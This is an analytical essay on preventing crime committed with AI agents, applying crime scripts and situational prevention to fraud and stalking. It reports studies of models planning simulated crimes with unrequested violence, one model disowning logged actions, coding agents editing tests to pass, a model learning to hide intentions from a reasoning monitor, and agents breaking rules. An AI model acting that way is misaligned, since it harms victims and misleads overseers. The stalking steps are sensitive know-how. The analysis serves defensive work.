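In the multiplication it makes no difference which of the five steps the safeguard weakens. What matters is how good the substitute is, so a designer would do better to protect a step with poor substitutes than the one where the agent is most impressive. (Whether offenders really find substitutes is a question for the studies of displacement.)

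The offender can also start again. At 33 per cent per attempt, three separate attempts give a 70 per cent chance of at least one success, higher than the 59 per cent for a single attempt with no safeguard. If an agent makes attempts easy to repeat, a safeguard may have to limit how many the offender can make as well as how likely each is to succeed.

The steps in a real crime are seldom independent, partly because the same skill, or the same agent, helps with all of them. Suppose a crime has five steps, and half of all offenders succeed at each step 90 per cent of the time while the other half succeed only 10 per cent of the time. The average success rate for each step is 50 per cent, and multiplying those averages gives an overall success rate of about 3 per cent. The actual rate is about 30 per cent, because nearly all the successes come from the skilled half.

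Steps can also affect each other directly. An employee who becomes suspicious at one step will be harder to fool at the next. The offender may also notice and repair a mistake, so that a failure doesn't end the offence. Kothamasu and colleagues found no consistent trend in success with the number of pieces in a task, though tasks with more pieces should succeed less often if the chance of overall success were the product of the chances at each step.

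### Whole crimes in simulation

A test of single steps can't show how well an agent would recover from its mistakes. In *VirtualCrime*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models plan and carry out entire crimes in a world described in text. Each run uses three models: an attacker, a judge and a world manager. The attacker has a criminal goal and a team of up to four. On each turn it learns only what its team could observe, revises its plan and proposes one action. The judge, which has the full state of the world, checks whether the action is feasible and assigns a probability to each possible outcome. A program draws one outcome at random. The world manager then works out the consequences, including how guards, police and bystanders react. The attacker loses if they catch the team.

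The 40 tasks combine 11 settings, such as a hospital, a prison and a shopping mall, with 14 objectives ranging from theft and smuggling to kidnapping and arson. Each of eight models attempted every task three times, for 120 runs per model and 960 in all. A run could last up to 60 turns.

On an average turn, the judges placed between 73 per cent (for DeepSeek-R1) and 88 per cent (for Gemini 2.5 Pro) of the probability on outcomes other than failure. Each figure is the median from four judges. The share of runs that ended in a completed crime varied far more, from 14 to 71 per cent.

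Success on individual turns was a poor predictor of whether an agent completed the crime. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a non-failure rate of 84 per cent per turn and Doubao-1.6 had 80 per cent, but Claude completed 14 per cent of its crimes and Doubao 71 per cent. Multiplying the per-turn rates over the same number of turns would have put Claude slightly ahead. The scoring may partly explain the discrepancy. When the judge considered a turn free of risk, its instructions allowed it to record only a success or an infeasible action, so an attacker could build up a good record by walking about and watching. Partial success also counted as non-failure. Analysts who have only step-by-step scores should therefore be cautious about multiplying them to estimate overall success.

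In 133 of the 960 runs, the attacker tried to use force or cause damage that its objective didn't require, including 26 runs in which it attempted lethal force or catastrophic destruction. Tang and colleagues counted these attempts whether or not they succeeded in the simulation. The rate ranged from 5 per cent of runs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, and it did not correlate with how well the models executed their turns. For someone marking a script, this means an agent could turn a theft into an assault that the offender never asked for, a risk that might discourage an offender who wants to avoid attention from using one.

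The models were better at handling people than at technical work. Two of the eight models, Doubao-1.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also rated every run from 1 to 5 for deception, coordination, hiding evidence and technical sophistication. Qwen3-Max reached the top level for deception in 25 per cent of its runs and for coordination in 17 per cent, but for technical sophistication in only 3 per cent. No other model did better on technical sophistication, although every setting contained surveillance systems that the attacker could have tried to hack. In one simulated kidnapping, the attacker used a false identity to get the victim into a car without force. Steps that depend on somebody's cooperation are therefore a sensible place to start marking, at least until someone repeats the test with newer models.

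Five people also played the attacker under the same rules. Up to three of them tried each task, and together they solved 19 of the 40. Tang and colleagues used this result only to show that the tasks were possible. It is weak evidence of whether an agent is better than the offender's other means, because the players were researchers, students and engineers, and a task counted as solved if any of them managed it.

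The simulation is limited as evidence about real agents. It assigned the models a criminal role and told them they were in a simulation, so it measured what they did in that role, not whether they would accept it. Tang and colleagues regard the results as a conservative bound because they gave the models no outside tools. However, the test also made the attacker's task easier by supplying obedient accomplices, and finding such people is one of the harder steps in many real scripts.

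AI models also decided what worked, acting as judge and world manager. Two human annotators reviewed 25 runs and gave both roles good marks in more than 80 per cent of cases. The four judge models largely agreed on which attackers were better, but not on how good they were. On the same turns, one judge's average non-failure rate was 71 per cent and another's was 87 per cent. The rates of completed crimes come from the runs in which Doubao-1.6 was both judge and world manager, and it was also the attacker with the most wins. A check found no favouritism in its scoring of single turns but didn't cover wins.

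All eight attacker models date from 2025, and their developers have since replaced them. The simulation is therefore better evidence of which kinds of steps those models did well than of how often a current agent would succeed.

An agent's log is better evidence of what it did than the agent's own account. Tang and colleagues showed eight models the logs of their own runs and asked what they had done. Six acknowledged their actions at least 88 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 88 per cent of cases at first, but in only 6 per cent after the researchers said that the crime had been real and brought up responsibility.

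### Tests of agents that use software

Many newer tests give an agent a harmful task and record whether it refuses. Early results were poor. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, completed about half of the harmful tasks in a test called AgentHarm, even though no one tried to trick it. That score is too old for an analyst to use as a measure of what agents do today.

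Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models gives more recent figures. Claude Mythos 5.1 refused 86 per cent of 112 harmful tasks on a computer, which covered surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse, while Claude Opus 5, an earlier model, refused 94 per cent. Mythos 5.1 also refused 90 per cent of malicious coding requests. Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards it applies to its products. It notes that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. Offenders could exploit this by lying about their purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful agent requests, such as fraud, more safely than its predecessor, but gives no figures.

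A refusal rate depends heavily on how blatant the tasks are. Kothamasu and colleagues also ran three of their agents on an older test, where the agents refused only 11 to 29 per cent of tasks. Two of the three had refused about 90 per cent of the whole tasks in the new test. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* reports that in SafePro, a 2026 test of work in 51 occupations, most models behaved unsafely about half the time or more, and instructions to be safe lowered the rate by only 5 to 10 per cent. An analyst should therefore choose the test whose tasks most resemble the step. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) describes a test for browser agents, with 100 tasks that include phishing, fraud and defamation, and another for agents that operate a desktop computer, with 44 tasks that include harassment and forged identity documents. *AgentHazard*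 (2026) covers harm that arises only when an agent combines actions that each look plausible.

The analyst also needs to know how the agent treats honest users, since an agent that refuses everything would get a perfect score. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) explains that AgentHarm and another test, SafeArena, prevent this by pairing each harmful request with a harmless counterpart. In the coding test, Mythos 5.1 helped with 98 per cent of the legitimate requests.

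One of Anthropic's tests shows why ability and refusal should be marked separately. Anthropic asked models to run a deceptive political campaign for several weeks on simulated social media, with obstacles such as account bans. A version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training scored 29.5 out of 32 in one scenario and 28.5 in the other, while the fully trained version refused to take part. So the model can do the work, but its refusal prevents it. Another model simulated the people being influenced, and Anthropic considers Mythos 5.1's effect on real people unproven.

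### Robots under the control of language models

Analysts could once safely assume that an AI agent couldn't carry out the physical steps in a crime script. General-purpose language models can now control robot arms without special training, and they are improving fast. *Inspect Robots* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested them on four tasks with a real two-armed robot: stacking bowls, putting things in a safe, sorting objects and capping a pen. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 33 percentage points higher than the company's GPT-5.6 Sol from that summer.

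Models may refuse dangerous requests less often when they can act on them. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, gave seven models five dangerous instructions, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73 per cent of the written requests, but only 18 to 25 per cent when they controlled a simulated robot, depending on how they controlled it. On the real robot, six models refused in 18 per cent of 612 trials in which they directed the position of the grippers. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had refused every written request, refused none on the real robot.

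The records suggest several reasons why models carried out the dangerous tasks. Often the model misidentified the object. Sometimes it named the object correctly but didn't work out what would happen. In the 174 runs where a model put the can on the burner, it never mentioned pressure, fire or explosion. In a few cases a model recognised a doll and stabbed it after refusing in writing to do so. Most of the refusals were in the doll task. Leet and colleagues found that no model refused any of their other three dangerous tasks more than 5 per cent of the time, but the two papers share tasks, a type of robot and several researchers, so neither independently confirms the other.

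*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) found a more uneven pattern. In each of eleven laboratory and household tasks, the instruction was innocent but something in the scene made it dangerous. In one task, the operator told the model to put away whatever needed to be kept cold, which meant putting a Salmonella culture in a fridge reserved for reagents. If the model declined, the operator pressed it up to three times. Across six models, the rate of unsafe actions rose from 14 per cent in chat to 47 per cent when the models controlled a simulated arm. The whole increase came from the three models with downloadable weights, whose rate rose by 65 percentage points. The three closed models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, showed no measurable change.

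Every model that Sun and colleagues tested was closed, and each refused less when it controlled the robot. Both studies tested GPT-6 Astra. The tasks, robots and counting methods differed between the studies, and nobody has yet isolated which difference explains the results. Until someone does, a mark for a physical step should include the model and how it controls the robot, because it is wrong to say in general that robots refuse or that they comply.

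Alt also found that in 73 per cent of the unsafe episodes, the model had flagged the danger before acting, so better recognition alone would not have prevented those episodes. Crime may be even harder to recognise, because a robot picking up a parcel makes the same movements whoever owns it.

These robots were arms at a table. None committed an offence, and most of their tasks resembled accidents more than crimes. An analyst could reasonably mark "move a small object within reach" as something an agent can do now, based on laboratory evidence. The tests don't support the same mark for going to somebody's front door, where hiring a person is still more realistic.

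## Choosing a safeguard for each step

Designers usually have several ways to hinder a step that an agent could carry out. In the payment fraud, for example, an agent writes to an employee while posing as the boss. The model could refuse to write the message, the email service could hold it for an hour, or the firm could require a phone call before anybody pays. Different organisations control these safeguards, and each safeguard places a different burden on honest people. A designer at one of these organisations will naturally think first of what it can do, so it helps to start from a list that somebody else drew up.

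### Twenty-five techniques

The list of 25 techniques grew out of Clarke's 1997 list of 16, nearly all of which concerned opportunity. Richard Wortley, writing from environmental psychology, objected that the earlier list neglected whatever in a setting makes people want to offend. Cornish and Clarke (2003), in *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions*, worked most of his suggestions into a longer list, which added the aim of reducing provocations. They called the new list provisional and suggested that the order of its aims roughly reflected their relative importance, with effort and risk ahead of provocations and excuses.

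The techniques and older examples in the table below come from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention*. The agent safeguards are suggestions made by analogy with them. The last column shows whether each safeguard is meant to change the behaviour of the human offender, the agent or both.

| Aim and technique | Older example | Safeguard for agents | Controller | Acts on |
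|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort: harden targets | Steering locks | Account holder confirms payments and changes of address | Guardian | Both |
| Effort: control access | Entry phones | Permission limits: only the accounts and devices the task needs | Place manager | Both |
| Effort: screen exits | Merchandise tags | Checks on outgoing messages, files and payments | Place manager | Both |
| Effort: deflect offenders | Street closures | Forwarding a message without revealing the person's address | Place manager | Offender |
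| Effort: control tools | Disabling stolen phones | Refusal by the model, spending caps, limits on bulk messages | Handler | Both |
| Risk: extend guardianship | Carrying a phone | Alerts to people when an agent acts in their name | Guardian | Offender |
| Risk: assist natural surveillance | Street lighting | Labels on automated messages, and a way to report them | Place manager | Offender |
| Risk: reduce anonymity | Taxi driver IDs | Identity checks on whoever runs the agent | Place manager | Offender |
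| Risk: use place managers | Two clerks in a shop | Approval by a second employee | Place manager | Both |
| Risk: strengthen formal surveillance | Burglar alarms | Logs, automated monitors and human reviewers | Handler | Mainly offender |
| Rewards: conceal targets | Off-street parking | Home addresses hidden by default | Guardian | Both |
| Rewards: remove targets | Removable car radio | Single-use card numbers in place of a stored card | Guardian | Both |
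| Rewards: identify property | Property marking | Marked files and passwords that reveal misuse | Guardian | Offender |
| Rewards: disrupt markets | Monitoring pawn shops | Removal of listings for stolen accounts | Place manager | Offender |
| Rewards: deny benefits | Ink tags | Delays on large payments to new recipients, so that a bank can cancel them | Place manager | Offender |
| Provocations: reduce frustration | Efficient queues | A permitted way to stop and report an impossible task | Handler | Agent |
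| Provocations: avoid disputes | Separate areas for rival fans | No sensible equivalent | None | None |
| Provocations: reduce emotional arousal | Controls on violent pornography | No sensible equivalent | None | None |
| Provocations: neutralise peer pressure | "It's OK to say No" | No authority for messages from other agents | Handler | Agent |
| Provocations: discourage imitation | Rapid repair of vandalism | Rapid removal of planted instructions | Place manager | Agent |
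| Excuses: set rules | Rental agreements | Clear rules on what the agent may touch and which instruction takes priority | Handler | Agent |
| Excuses: post instructions | "Private Property" | Notices that an agent can read on the system itself | Place manager | Agent |
| Excuses: alert conscience | Signed customs declarations | A declaration of purpose by the user | Handler | Offender |
| Excuses: assist compliance | Litter bins | An easy official way to request data or consent | Place manager | Both |
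| Excuses: control drugs and alcohol | Breathalysers in pubs | No sensible equivalent | None | None |

Three techniques have no sensible equivalent for AI agents because they assume somebody who can get angry, aroused or drunk. The human offender can, but a company that provides agents can do little about it. Forcing an equivalent, for instance by calling two agents with conflicting instructions a dispute, would only repeat the advice to set clear rules.

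Some of the other entries are weak. For example, an offender will lie in a declaration of purpose, although the lie may later be useful as evidence. Several safeguards could also go in more than one row. Confirmation by the account holder, for instance, makes a theft both harder and more likely to be discovered. Cornish and Clarke accepted that placing a measure was often a matter of judgement, so the number of rows a design covers doesn't show how good it is.

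Being listed in the table doesn't mean that a safeguard works, either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that evidence on how well safeguards work across the many real uses of AI is limited, and that developers vary widely in how much they disclose about theirs. The table is most useful for finding options, and the designer then has to judge which of them leaves the offender with the worst alternatives.

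### What can push an agent into an offence

Wortley's objection to the original list matters more for agents than it did for burglars. He used "precipitator" for anything in a setting that makes a person want to offend, and described four kinds. A prompt puts the idea in someone's head, as an open window may suggest a burglary. A pressure comes from other people, such as friends who are all stealing or a boss who wants the accounts altered. A permission makes the offence seem excusable, for example the belief that everyone takes bribes. A provocation is an irritant, such as frustration or crowding. In Wortley's model, precipitators first create the motive, and then the person weighs the opportunity.

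Lemieux and Abouzeid applied frameworks for prevention to incidents in which agents broke rules, and thought Wortley's four precipitators fitted more closely than the 25 techniques. One case involved a pressure, because a hesitating agent went ahead after another agent announced that they had authorisation. Another involved a permission, because the instructions stated that there was no internet access and the agent, in its written reasoning, treated this as a licence to continue. An exposed password would be a prompt, much like the open window.

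Cornish and Clarke were sceptical about how much crime precipitators explain. They distinguished a predatory offender, who arrives ready to commit a crime, from a mundane one, who has scruples but may overcome them, and a provoked one, who had not intended to commit a crime. Removing an opportunity can stop all three, but removing a precipitator does little to stop the predatory offender, who they thought was probably responsible for much of the serious and persistent crime. They thought precipitators mattered most in places such as prisons, where people cannot get away from them.

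An offence with a recruited agent can involve both kinds of participant. The stalker or thief arrives ready to offend, and a well-worded notice is unlikely to change that. The agent has no such plan. Its setting consists of the instructions, documents and messages that other people give it, and it can't leave that setting. In this respect it resembles the prisoner more than the car thief. It therefore makes sense to reduce opportunities for the offender and control precipitators for the agent. This division is an analogy, but researchers have begun to test parts of it.

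### Telling a model that somebody is watching

In September and October 2026, Ozer and Nti ran an experiment in which they told coding agents that a human auditor would review their changes. They registered their hypotheses and design before collecting the data. Five models attempted each of 20 tasks six times, once with and once without the notice about the auditor in each of three conditions: under no pressure, after repeated failure and criticism, and under threat of shutdown. A run counted as cheating if the agent edited the tests, or if its code passed the faulty test after the researchers had restored the original version. The measure therefore didn't depend on the agent's own report.

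The notice lowered the odds of cheating by an estimated 40 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a 65 per cent fall to a 2 per cent rise. After correction for the number of hypotheses, the p-value was 0.093, above the usual threshold of 0.05. So the experiment doesn't establish whether the notice works in general. The estimate is also an average, and the effect differed greatly between models.

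| Model | Cheated without the notice | Cheated with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% |
| Two Claude models | 0% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 (added later) | 95% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (added later) | 100% | 100% |

Ozer and Nti did not plan in advance to compare models, and they added the last two after seeing the main results. But a fall from 95 to 43 per cent and a model that cheated every time are both hard to dismiss. An operator who wants to rely on such a notice has to test it on the particular model.

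The notice also changed what DeepSeek and Qwen wrote in their reasoning, but neither cheated significantly less. Among the runs in which the agent cheated, the share that considered possible detection rose from 18 to 53 per cent for DeepSeek and from 17 to 62 per cent for Qwen. One Qwen agent edited a test that it had instructions not to touch, reasoning that an auditor would understand why the change was necessary, so the prospect of review seems to have led it to justify the edit rather than avoid it.

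The single sentence giving the specification priority worked much better than the notice. In 279 of those 280 later runs, the agents also reported the conflict. But the sentence resolved the exact conflict the researchers had built into the tasks, and an operator will seldom know in advance which conflict an agent will face.

In a follow-up experiment, a notice about monitoring had the opposite of its intended effect. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, put 1,260 agents into 420 teams of three and gave each team a shared chat. They told all the agents not to discuss their tasks, and told half of the teams that a human auditor reviewed the chat. Agents in the teams told about the auditor broke the rule about twice as often as the others. Perhaps the notice drew their attention to the chat and so prompted them to use it.

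The same experiment tested peer pressure by giving each team a fourth member with scripted messages. When this member said nothing, 62.9 per cent of the agents cheated. When it admitted to cheating and said everyone did it, 66.2 per cent cheated. When it said it had reported the problem honestly, 55.7 per cent cheated. The averages moved little because the messages affected only models whose behaviour was not already settled. Among agents that cheated, those with the dishonest teammate were also more likely to describe cheating as normal (13.7 per cent compared with 3.4 per cent). These results give some support to limiting the authority of messages from other agents, and perhaps to showing agents an honest example.

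Penalising a model for what a monitor detects can make the monitor less effective. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite an experiment in which researchers penalised a model during training whenever its written reasoning revealed bad intentions. The model learned to hide its intentions and went on misbehaving. Lemieux and Abouzeid compare this with drug dealers who respond to the police by changing how they deal, though the comparison is loose. A developer who relies on a monitor to detect crime should keep the monitor's alarms out of the training reward, or it may gradually stop detecting anything.

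### Deterring the person

All these notices addressed the model. A safeguard can deter an offender only if the offender notices it, and an offender using the agent might never see these notices, because operators usually put such text in instructions that users can't read.

According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 40*, a guide to making crime riskier for offenders, offenders say in interviews that they worry more about being caught than about the punishment. They can do a lot to avoid capture but little about the punishment once caught. Situational prevention therefore tries to raise the chance of capture rather than the severity of punishment. For agents, that favours identity checks when someone opens an account, visible notices that the service keeps logs, and prompt action on reports from recipients. A long list of penalties in the terms of use probably adds very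 little.

The offender's other options limit how well these safeguards work. Somebody with a stolen identity has less to fear from an identity check, and somebody who runs a downloaded model has no account to lose. When an offender hides instructions in a document, the user sees the warning, and the user may be the victim. Deterring the user is pointless in that track, so the safeguard has to limit what the agent can do, for example with a spending cap.

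### Who is in a position to act

Every safeguard needs a person or organisation to run it. Lemieux and Abouzeid assign responsibility for prevention according to what each party controls. The developer is the main handler, and also the place manager of its own test environments. A business or individual that deploys an agent is that agent's handler. Platforms are place managers, and the organisation whose systems an agent might attack is a guardian. The agent itself has no responsibility because it controls none of the conditions. The developer must carry out even the measures aimed at the model, such as training it to distrust other agents. This allocation covers only future prevention, not blame or legal liability.

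These roles transfer to agents fairly easily because routine activity theory takes the offender's motives as given. Analysts can ask who could have cut off an agent's network access even if they haven't decided what the agent wants. The theory's assumption that offender and target were physically together does not transfer, and neither does a human handler's emotional hold over the offender. A mother can restrain her son partly because he cares what she thinks of him, but a developer has no such hold over an agent and must rely on instructions, monitoring and the power to stop it.

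Lemieux and Abouzeid treat the person who deploys an agent as its handler, but they excluded incidents that a human had directed. In misuse, such as stalking or theft, that person may be the offender and want the offence to happen. The developer or a platform then has to take over as handler, and a guardian should not assume that anyone has. The offender may also have human handlers, such as an employer or a partner, who don't know that the agent exists.

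In three of the sequences that Lemieux and Abouzeid reconstructed, an outside organisation controlled the point where intervening was cheapest. In one, it was the service that opened accounts for the agent's false identities. Lemieux and Abouzeid add that being able to prevent harm does not by itself create a duty to do so. That seems right, particularly for small websites, which have neither the staff nor the income to check every visitor on behalf of a large AI company.

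The study cannot show that a missing controller caused the harm. It covered 18 incidents that became public between February and September 2026, and in every one an agent had broken a rule. It included no comparable cases in which nothing went wrong, and only one organisation reported its total number of runs. Suppose 15 of the 18 agents had no monitor. If the same proportion of uneventful runs also had no monitor, monitoring might make no difference.

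Lemieux and Abouzeid also acknowledge that a badly designed reward or a misconfigured test environment explains several incidents at least as well as any criminological theory. Even the successful repairs are hard to interpret. In one case, misbehaviour fell a hundredfold when the agents ran under the controls that the developer uses for its products, but the controls were applied together, so nobody can tell which of them was responsible.

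### Scripts for the people who intervene

A controller who is present may still do nothing. Danielle Reynald interviewed 217 residents about crimes they might see near their homes. Only 16 per cent said they were willing to intervene directly, and 20 per cent said they would take no action. Most preferred to call the police. *When scripts and guardianship unite*, by Leclerc and Reynald, therefore presents a crime script in reverse, which sets out what a bystander must do to stop an offence in a public place.

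The bystander intervention script has twelve stages. The bystander must be available and able to act, notice the offence, keep watching it, take responsibility and decide to intervene. The bystander then alerts others, approaches the offender, tries to talk them out of it and, if that fails, physically restrains them. The last two stages are helping the victim and reporting the crime. Some bystanders skip the middle stages and report the crime straight away.

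Leclerc and Reynald then used the 25 techniques in reverse, to find ways to make intervening easier, safer and more rewarding. They proposed free self-defence classes, publicity about citizens' powers of arrest, awards for those who help, and clear lines of sight so that people notice crimes. They called this a theoretical exercise, and it remains untested. It is useful to designers because it separates the different ways a guardian can fail.

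Suppose an agent starts moving money out of someone's account at three in the morning. Either a reviewer must be on duty or a rule must hold the payment until one is. The reviewer has to notice the alert among many others, see the earlier steps to make sense of it, and know that the decision is theirs. They must be able to pause the payment without a manager's signature and know that nobody will punish them for an honest mistake. They then have to reach the account holder through contact details that the agent could not have changed.

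Improving a safeguard at one stage doesn't help if the process stops at another. In the attack on Hugging Face, the security system detected the signs but did not summon the team, so a more sensitive detector might have achieved nothing. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that OpenAI has since adopted a rule for a later stage, which requires its responders to pause any activity they can't clear within 30 minutes. Responders no longer have to be certain that something is wrong before stopping it, and doing nothing becomes harder to justify than pausing the activity.

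### How many alarms are false

Reviewers also stop taking alarms seriously when nearly all of them are false, which is likely when abuse is rare. For example, a hypothetical service receives 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are part of an offence. Its check detects 90 per cent of the abusive requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones, so reviewers receive 900 true alarms and about 100,000 false ones.

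The check catches 900 of the 1,000 abusive requests. It also flags 1 per cent of the other 9,999,000, which is 99,990. Of the 100,890 flags in total, 900 are correct:

900 ÷ (900 + 99,990) = 0.9 per cent

Catching more of the abusive requests barely raises the share of flagged requests that are abusive. Harmless requests outnumber abusive ones by about 10,000 to one, so even if a check caught every abusive request, only 1 per cent of the requests it flagged would be abusive. Cutting the false alarm rate to a tenth of its former level raises that share to 8 per cent.

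A crime script suggests another approach. If the offence requires several steps, the service can wait for a second signal from a different step, such as an unusual payment after a suspicious search. Suppose the second check has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first check's mistakes. It catches 90 per cent of the 900 abusive cases that remain, which is 810, and flags 1 per cent of the 99,990 false alarms, which is about 1,000:

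810 ÷ (810 + 1,000) = 45 per cent

| Hypothetical check | Abusive cases caught | Harmless cases flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 900 | 99,990 | 0.9% |
| One signal, with a tenth of the false alarms | 900 | 9,999 | 8% |
| Two independent signals | 810 | About 1,000 | 45% |
| Two signals that share some mistakes | 810 | 9,999 | 7% |

At five minutes per flag, reviewing the cases flagged by one signal would take about 8,400 hours. Flagging only cases with both signals would cut that to about 150 hours, but it would also raise the number of missed cases from 100 to 190.

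The assumption that the two checks make mistakes independently is doubtful. Someone who delivers court papers looks up strangers' addresses and then pays people to go there, so the same honest work could trigger both checks. The last row of the table shows that most of the benefit disappears if the second check repeats a tenth of the first one's false alarms instead of a hundredth. A designer should measure how often the two checks make mistakes about the same people before claiming the 45 per cent figure.

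The calculation also assumes that one organisation can see both steps. If an offender searches through one company and pays through another, each company may see only one signal. Even a service that can see both has already let the first step through if it waits for the second signal. It could reasonably respond to the first signal with something minor and reversible, such as a log entry or a short delay, and save refusal and human review for the second.

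### Refusal, delay and review

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the service responds and on the step involved. If the service refused every request flagged by the single check, it would turn away 111 honest requests for each abusive one. With two independent signals, it would turn away between one and two honest requests for each abusive one. An honest person refused help with a letter can write it alone, but someone refused access to their own money may miss a rent payment.

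A refusal also lets the offender know that the attempt has failed, which can prompt another. Wortley thought that committed offenders might see conspicuous barriers as a challenge and try harder. Cornish and Clarke replied that many ways of reducing opportunity are unobtrusive, but conceded that the obtrusive ones might backfire. A model's refusal is about as obtrusive as a safeguard can be, and the offender can reword the request with almost no effort.

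Delay is gentler and suits steps where honest users are seldom in a hurry, such as a first payment to a stranger. A human offender may get bored or lose their nerve while waiting, but an agent won't, so the delay helps only if a person uses the time, such as an account holder who sees an alert and objects. Delay can also harm users who need to act quickly, such as someone booking transport to escape a violent partner.

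Human review handles ambiguous cases best, because a reviewer can consider context that a simple check ignores. It is also the most intrusive response, since a stranger reads what somebody wrote in private. Critics have long argued that situational crime prevention threatens civil liberties. Cornish and Clarke acknowledged the criticism in 2003 but left it to others to discuss.

The privacy objection is more serious for agents than for most of the older measures. A street camera records people walking past, but an agent's log may contain its user's letters, debts and medical appointments, along with details of other people who never agreed to be recorded. Combining signals from several steps improves accuracy because it connects what someone looked up with what they wrote and bought, but those connections also reveal more about that person. If several companies pooled their logs, they would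 create a record that thieves would want to steal and that a dishonest employee could use to find a former partner. Identity checks carry a similar risk for people who need to stay anonymous because they are hiding from someone.

The people an agent gathers information about have privacy interests too. An agent that compiles a stranger's address, workplace and daily routine has already intruded on that person, who can't object without knowing about it. A service that kept no logs would protect its users' privacy but leave that person less protected.

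Many of the safeguards in the table don't require anyone to read anything. Permission limits, spending caps, single-use card numbers and hidden addresses apply to everyone alike and need no judgement about who looks suspicious. They still block some legitimate use. For example, a charity that writes to thousands of donors may reach a limit on bulk messages, but it can ask for a higher limit, and a refusal affects only the charity. It makes sense to try these measures first and reserve monitoring for steps that no fixed limit can protect.

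A service that does monitor can limit the intrusion. Companies could tell each other that a check had raised a flag without sharing the messages behind it, and delete the record after a short time if no second signal appeared. Those who run the checks can keep the details secret so that offenders don't learn to avoid them, but a person whose payment is on hold should at least be told about the hold and whom to call.

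## Stalking worked through

Stalking covers several different crimes. Somebody obsessed with a celebrity has to find out where the celebrity lives and may never get close. A man pursuing a former girlfriend may already have her password, know when she goes to the gym and have her mother's phone number. Pursuing a former partner is therefore a separate track of the script. The offender starts with information that other stalkers have to gather, so an AI agent has less to add at first.

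A recent case in Florida contains most of the steps. Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old financial analyst, began writing to ChatGPT in March 2026 about the end of a six-month relationship. He described his former girlfriend's hobbies, the places she often went and his jealousy of other men, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), which relays USA Today's account of the court records. He also contacted her by phone, text and social media. She tried several times to block him, but he kept contacting her from temporary numbers, according to 爱范儿's *第一个被AI报警抓进去的人* (2026). His messages to ChatGPT turned into threats to kill her, and he later threatened her family too.

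### A script that repeats

Other cases and research on technology-enabled abuse add steps that the Florida case lacks, such as getting into accounts. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026) lists 17 types of such abuse and 28 means of committing it, from shared phone plans to connected cars, all compiled from earlier studies. The list doesn't give the order in which abusers act, so the sequence in the table below is a draft based on a handful of cases.

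| Step | What an agent could add | Evidence | Nearest substitute | Best safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixation | A listener at any hour, who may feed the grievance | Weak: two cases with chatbots, one of them only alleged | Friends, online forums | A model that doesn't endorse the grievance |
| Gathering information | Constant watch on what the victim and their friends post | Analogy with ordinary notifications | Search engines, mutual friends, memory | Limits on repeated searches about one private person |
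| Locating | An address or routine worked out from small clues | Analogy | Shared phone plan, hidden tracker, following the victim | Hidden addresses, tracker alerts |
| Gaining access | Advice, or operating devices through a shared account | Chatbot test for advice, analogy for action | Remembered passwords, accounts still shared | A private way for the victim to see and end shared access |
| Repeated contact | Endless varied messages, or posing as the victim | Court record for posing, analogy for messages | New phone numbers, fake profiles, strangers | Blocks that cover the person, not one account |
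| Escalation | Fake sexual images, rehearsal of violence | Court record for images, weak for rehearsal | Photo editing, going in person | Human review of threats, with reports to police |
| Evading consequences | New identities, created as fast as platforms close them | Analogy | Disposable accounts made by hand | Records kept long enough for the police to use |

A stalker seldom goes through the steps just once from beginning to end. Each time the victim blocks a number or moves house, the offender goes back to an earlier step and may be in contact again within minutes. Every unwanted message is part of the offence, so the script has no single main act. A safeguard that stops the last steps but does not stop the messages prevents only some of the harm.

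The offender's knowledge of the victim goes out of date. While the couple still share a phone plan, the offender can find the victim's phone without any skill or help from an agent. Once the victim has a new number, address and passwords, the offender has to search like anyone else. An agent then becomes much more useful, just when the victim most needs to stay hidden. An analyst should therefore mark the script twice, once for the weeks after the separation and once for after the victim has moved.

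Abusers may need little effort to evade consequences. Refuge, a British domestic abuse charity, reports that its specialist technology team has never supported a survivor whose abuser was convicted of threatening to share an intimate image, although survivors had gone to the police.

### Personal searches

A search for a named person's address is one of the most innocent-looking steps in the script. A stalker may be trying to find a victim who has moved. But a victim may be checking whether their own new address is online, or may need the abuser's address so that a court can serve an order on him. A model that sees one such request can't reliably tell these people apart.

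Offenders could also automate part of this step before agents existed. James Florence, a computer professional in Massachusetts, had a website that collects personal data notify him when the biographical details of two women he was stalking changed. He admitted this in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Agreed Upon Statement of Facts* (2025), which accompanied his guilty plea. An agent could go further by combining such changes with clues from other sources, but the case did not involve that.

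The website that holds the address is probably the best place to stop the search, because it can hide the address from people and agents alike. An agent's developer can also limit how often the agent looks up the same private person, because someone with an honest reason usually needs an address once, while a stalker's agent might search for it every morning.

### The study behind the October report

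In October, Mehrotra (2026) reported on the website Digital Trends, in *AI chatbots are falling prey to manipulative prompts*, that chatbots could help stalkers spy on their victims. The article's keywords include ChatGPT, Claude and two chatbots for victims of domestic abuse, Ruth and Aimee. Prakash and colleagues tested exactly these four, so the article is almost certainly based on their study.

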